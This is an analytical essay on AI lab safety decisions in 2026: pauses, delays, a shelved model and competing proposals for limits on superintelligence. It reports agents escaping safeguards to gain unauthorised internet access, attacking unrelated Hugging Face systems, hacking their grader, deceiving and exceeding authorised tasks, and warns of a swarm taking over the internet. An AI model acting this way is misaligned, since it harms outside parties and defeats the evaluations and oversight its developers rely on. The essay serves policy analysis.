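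Anthropic's main safety policy, the scaling policy, did not require it to hold back the model over cyber risks. GovAI noticed that the February revision had just removed, without explanation, the policy's references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal risk category. Anthropic was more cautious that spring than its written commitments suggested, but outsiders cannot rely on this caution because nothing obliges the company to repeat it.

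### OpenAI's pause and a shelved model

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

The pause is weaker evidence of conviction than a delay not prompted by an accident, because a company with no beliefs about superintelligence might also stop a machine that was breaking into other people's computers. On the other hand, OpenAI had little control over the timing, whereas a company that chooses when to be cautious can wait until caution requires little sacrifice.

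OpenAI's two-week pause covered only part of its training, so it set the company back by two weeks at most. If OpenAI was three months ahead of its nearest rival, that was about a sixth of its lead. If it was behind, the leader got up to two weeks further ahead. Restricting Astra in August affected OpenAI's computing even less, because the company moved most of the chips to other models within a week.

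OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it was about to start selling the model, with a release planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than earlier models and worse at staying within its authorised tasks.

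OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for a new flagship and could use the previous one in the meantime. The decision also made commercial sense, because few businesses want an agent that deceives them or acts without authorisation, and one bad accident could have cost OpenAI more than a month of sales. This doesn't make the decision less useful. But when a safety test also measures product quality, safety and commercial motives favour the same choice, so the decision is weak evidence of which motive was stronger.

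### The attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's change of mind

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Amodei's September account of the attack, OpenAI's swarm of agents attacked systems unrelated to its task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm also tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

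Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His other reason for slowing down was that he had seen AI research accelerate since about the summer.

He proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would take in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do, to check whether it was keeping its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as it could be verified. The steps need not happen strictly in this order.

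Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe. Amodei distinguished this from the pause that campaigners had demanded in 2023. He wrote that the models of that year offered researchers little to study, could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception. In November, he still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

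This explains why slowing down is more useful in 2026 than it was in 2023, but not why Amodei waited until September to call for it. Models had become useful to study well before then, and as late as January he thought a substantial slowdown untenable. The acceleration and the attack explain the timing better, because both were new and would worry somebody who believed what Anthropic's founders said they believed.

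The change also suited the company in some ways. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in the lead, and by then Anthropic was at or near the front. A rival's accident is also a convenient reason to call for tougher rules. But Amodei warned against dismissing the attack as one company's failure. He acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic and said every frontier company should act as though the attack had happened to it.

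Anthropic has not always been so even-handed. Mowshowitz notes that in its letter to Congress, which it later walked back, Anthropic did not treat Claude's hacking of outsiders as "evidence of misaligned goals". Staff who share Hubinger's fears would presumably have wanted Congress to take any warning sign from Claude at least as seriously as one from OpenAI's agents.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

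On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November until January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to safety projects. If all of them stay there for six weeks, they will add more than eleven person-years of safety work.

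Amodei said no accident forced the delay. The scaling policy apparently did not require it either, since rivals were rarely more than a few months behind and Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that none would soon catch up. In February the company had given up its promise to stop alone, but in November it stopped one important activity alone. The delay is therefore some of the better evidence that Anthropic will be cautious when it doesn't have to be.

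The six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead, but it applies to pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Lifland's group calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei probably described the effect on the next product fairly, but the effect on the race to superintelligence may be very small.

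Shareholders did not seem to punish Anthropic for delaying the training of its model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. They may have risen for other reasons, and one day's trading is poor evidence of what a delay will cost over a year. The announcement also came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, when the company had already raised $81 billion.

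Anthropic's other new measure affects recursive self-improvement more directly. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait fourteen days before using the model for research into making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

If the effect is proportional to the length of the wait, Lifland's figure of about two months for the longer version implies that a fourteen-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by roughly nine to fourteen days. This crude estimate suggests that the shorter, less publicised delay could slow dangerous progress several times as much as the six weeks without pretraining.

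The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 shows how much caution Anthropic is willing to exercise alone. The company can argue that a longer wait would let less careful rivals overtake it, and that it is asking for a law because it can't safely go further without one. It gave the same argument for dropping the promise to pause. The argument is consistent, and it implies that Anthropic's unilateral measures will tend to be much weaker than the ones it thinks are needed.

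### What OpenAI has proposed

OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day, calling for frontier labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Labs would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold.

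Altman and Brockman argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and thought every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. This goes further than OpenAI's 2023 plan, in which the labs would slow down at critical junctures and then continue. Under OpenAI's new proposal, they might stop at some level of intelligence for a long time. But the promise leaves open who decides which ways of building superintelligence are acceptable.

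OpenAI had already given its rivals more concrete information by publishing its perplexity losses. With a loss of 2.0, a base model (the product of pretraining) is about as uncertain of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely options. With a loss of 1.9, the number of options falls to about 6.7. Models with slightly lower losses have tended to be noticeably more capable.

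Labs might turn the figures into a shared limit by agreeing, for example, that no model's loss on the same secret text may fall below 1.9 until outside auditors accept the safeguards for such a model. The main difficulty is that labs now make models much more capable after pretraining, by teaching them to reason and use tools, and this need not lower the loss. A lab could therefore respect the limit and still build a far more dangerous model. Even so, publishing such closely guarded figures meant giving up more than calling for limits in general.

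### What the White House Accord leaves out

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have signed up to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. They are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

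The commitments are voluntary, and all six companies are American. The accord also sets no limit on how fast they may advance, which pacing would require. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its own procedures, but a company whose procedures allow it to double its pace every year could do so and pass the audit. Still, any later agreement to slow down would need people inside the labs who could check compliance, and the accord may help to put them there.

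### Why the proposals have not met

Amodei mainly wants to limit how fast AI improves, while Altman and Brockman mainly want to limit how far it gets ahead of people. A lab could wait 90 days after every model and still pass any ceiling on capability within a few years, or it could race to the ceiling as fast as possible and then stop. The proposals would work better together, since a speed limit gives people time to decide where the ceiling should be.

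The two companies' proposals already overlap. Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", and OpenAI wants proof of safeguards before each threshold. Pachocki had called for common safety standards in September, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*. The perplexity figures and Anthropic's delay also concern the same stage of training. If Anthropic said how low it would let its loss fall before its safeguards improved, the two companies could negotiate over a specific number.

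The law is one obstacle to coordination. Amodei warned that some useful forms of it are legally challenging and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. The accord could have provided some of that support but did not address pace. The labs can still publish the terms they would accept and let a government turn the shared terms into a rule.

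Distrust of the kind Zarkesh described is probably another. Each company has a reason to suspect the other's preferred limit. A ceiling stops the leader first and gives everyone else time to catch up, so Anthropic may think it suits OpenAI. A slowdown that affects everyone equally keeps the companies in their current order, so OpenAI may think it suits Anthropic. The fourteen-day wait is an exception, because it restrains whichever company has just advanced the frontier.

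### Belief, interest or both

OpenAI and Anthropic both feared a reckless final race long before that fear was good for business. Brockman wanted OpenAI to say in early 2018 that it would not destroy the world in a close race, and Anthropic wrote its promise to pause when it was still behind OpenAI. They did not invent these worries for customers or shareholders. But the belief that a careful lab must stay in front is just as old, and in 2026 the two beliefs often implied different actions.

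Anthropic may have dropped its commitment to pause because it sincerely changed its mind about whether acting alone helps. But the decision also freed the company to do what it would have wanted to do anyway, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic had said in advance what would make it stop, as a lab whose motives are in doubt should, but it changed the condition before anyone could test it.

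By the end of November, Amodei was asking for rules that would restrict Anthropic more than those it had proposed six weeks earlier. Anthropic's draft bill in October would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei now wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with the new rules, as Mowshowitz notes with strong approval. Embarrassment over the draft may have contributed to the change.

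OpenAI's record is similarly mixed. Altman promised in 2023 to change OpenAI's plans significantly if its releases accelerated an unsafe race. By most accounts ChatGPT had already started one, and OpenAI kept releasing models. It turned towards limits after its agents had attacked another company. OpenAI did respond to evidence, but rather late, given what it had said it would watch for.

Both chief executives now say they would stop in some circumstances. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This statement and OpenAI's promise never to surrender human control would mean more if the companies described what evidence would be enough to make them stop.

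The hardest test is whether a lab will be cautious when a rival might overtake it. Amodei's nine costly decisions mostly involved other kinds of sacrifice. Anthropic annoyed politicians by supporting California's safety law, lost customers to rivals with looser biological filters, and gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control and supporting export controls cost it revenue but helped protect its lead, or at least America's. Of the nine, only the delay of Mythos seems to have given up a significant part of that lead. The November measures gave up a little more. OpenAI probably lost some ground by pausing too, though an accident had left it with less choice.

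On this evidence, both labs will accept delays of weeks or a few months when they can keep doing most of their research. Neither has yet stopped that research while a rival was in a position to pass it. For most of the decisions, one can say what would separate belief from interest:

| Decision | How it also served the company | What would be better evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops the promise to pause alone | Removed a rule that could have halted training while rivals continued | It delays a model when it has a clear lead, or matches safer rivals at real cost |
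| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Brought publicity and made the model harder to copy | It holds back another model for as long when a rival is about to release an equal one |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Spared customers an unreliable product | It shelves a model that customers would like but that fails a safety test |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Improved its reputation and the security of valuable weights | It extends the delay if safety work falls short, even while OpenAI trains |
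| Anthropic waits fourteen days | May make a stricter rule seem less necessary | It moves to 60 days as soon as OpenAI agrees to do the same |
| OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Would stop the leader first and let others catch up | It names a limit that its own next model would exceed |

The first of these tests may come in January. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. If the company publishes beforehand what has to improve, and then waits because those things have not improved enough, it will come close to doing what it promised in 2023. If it starts training in January without explaining what changed, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it did so because its safeguards were ready or because of competition from rivals.
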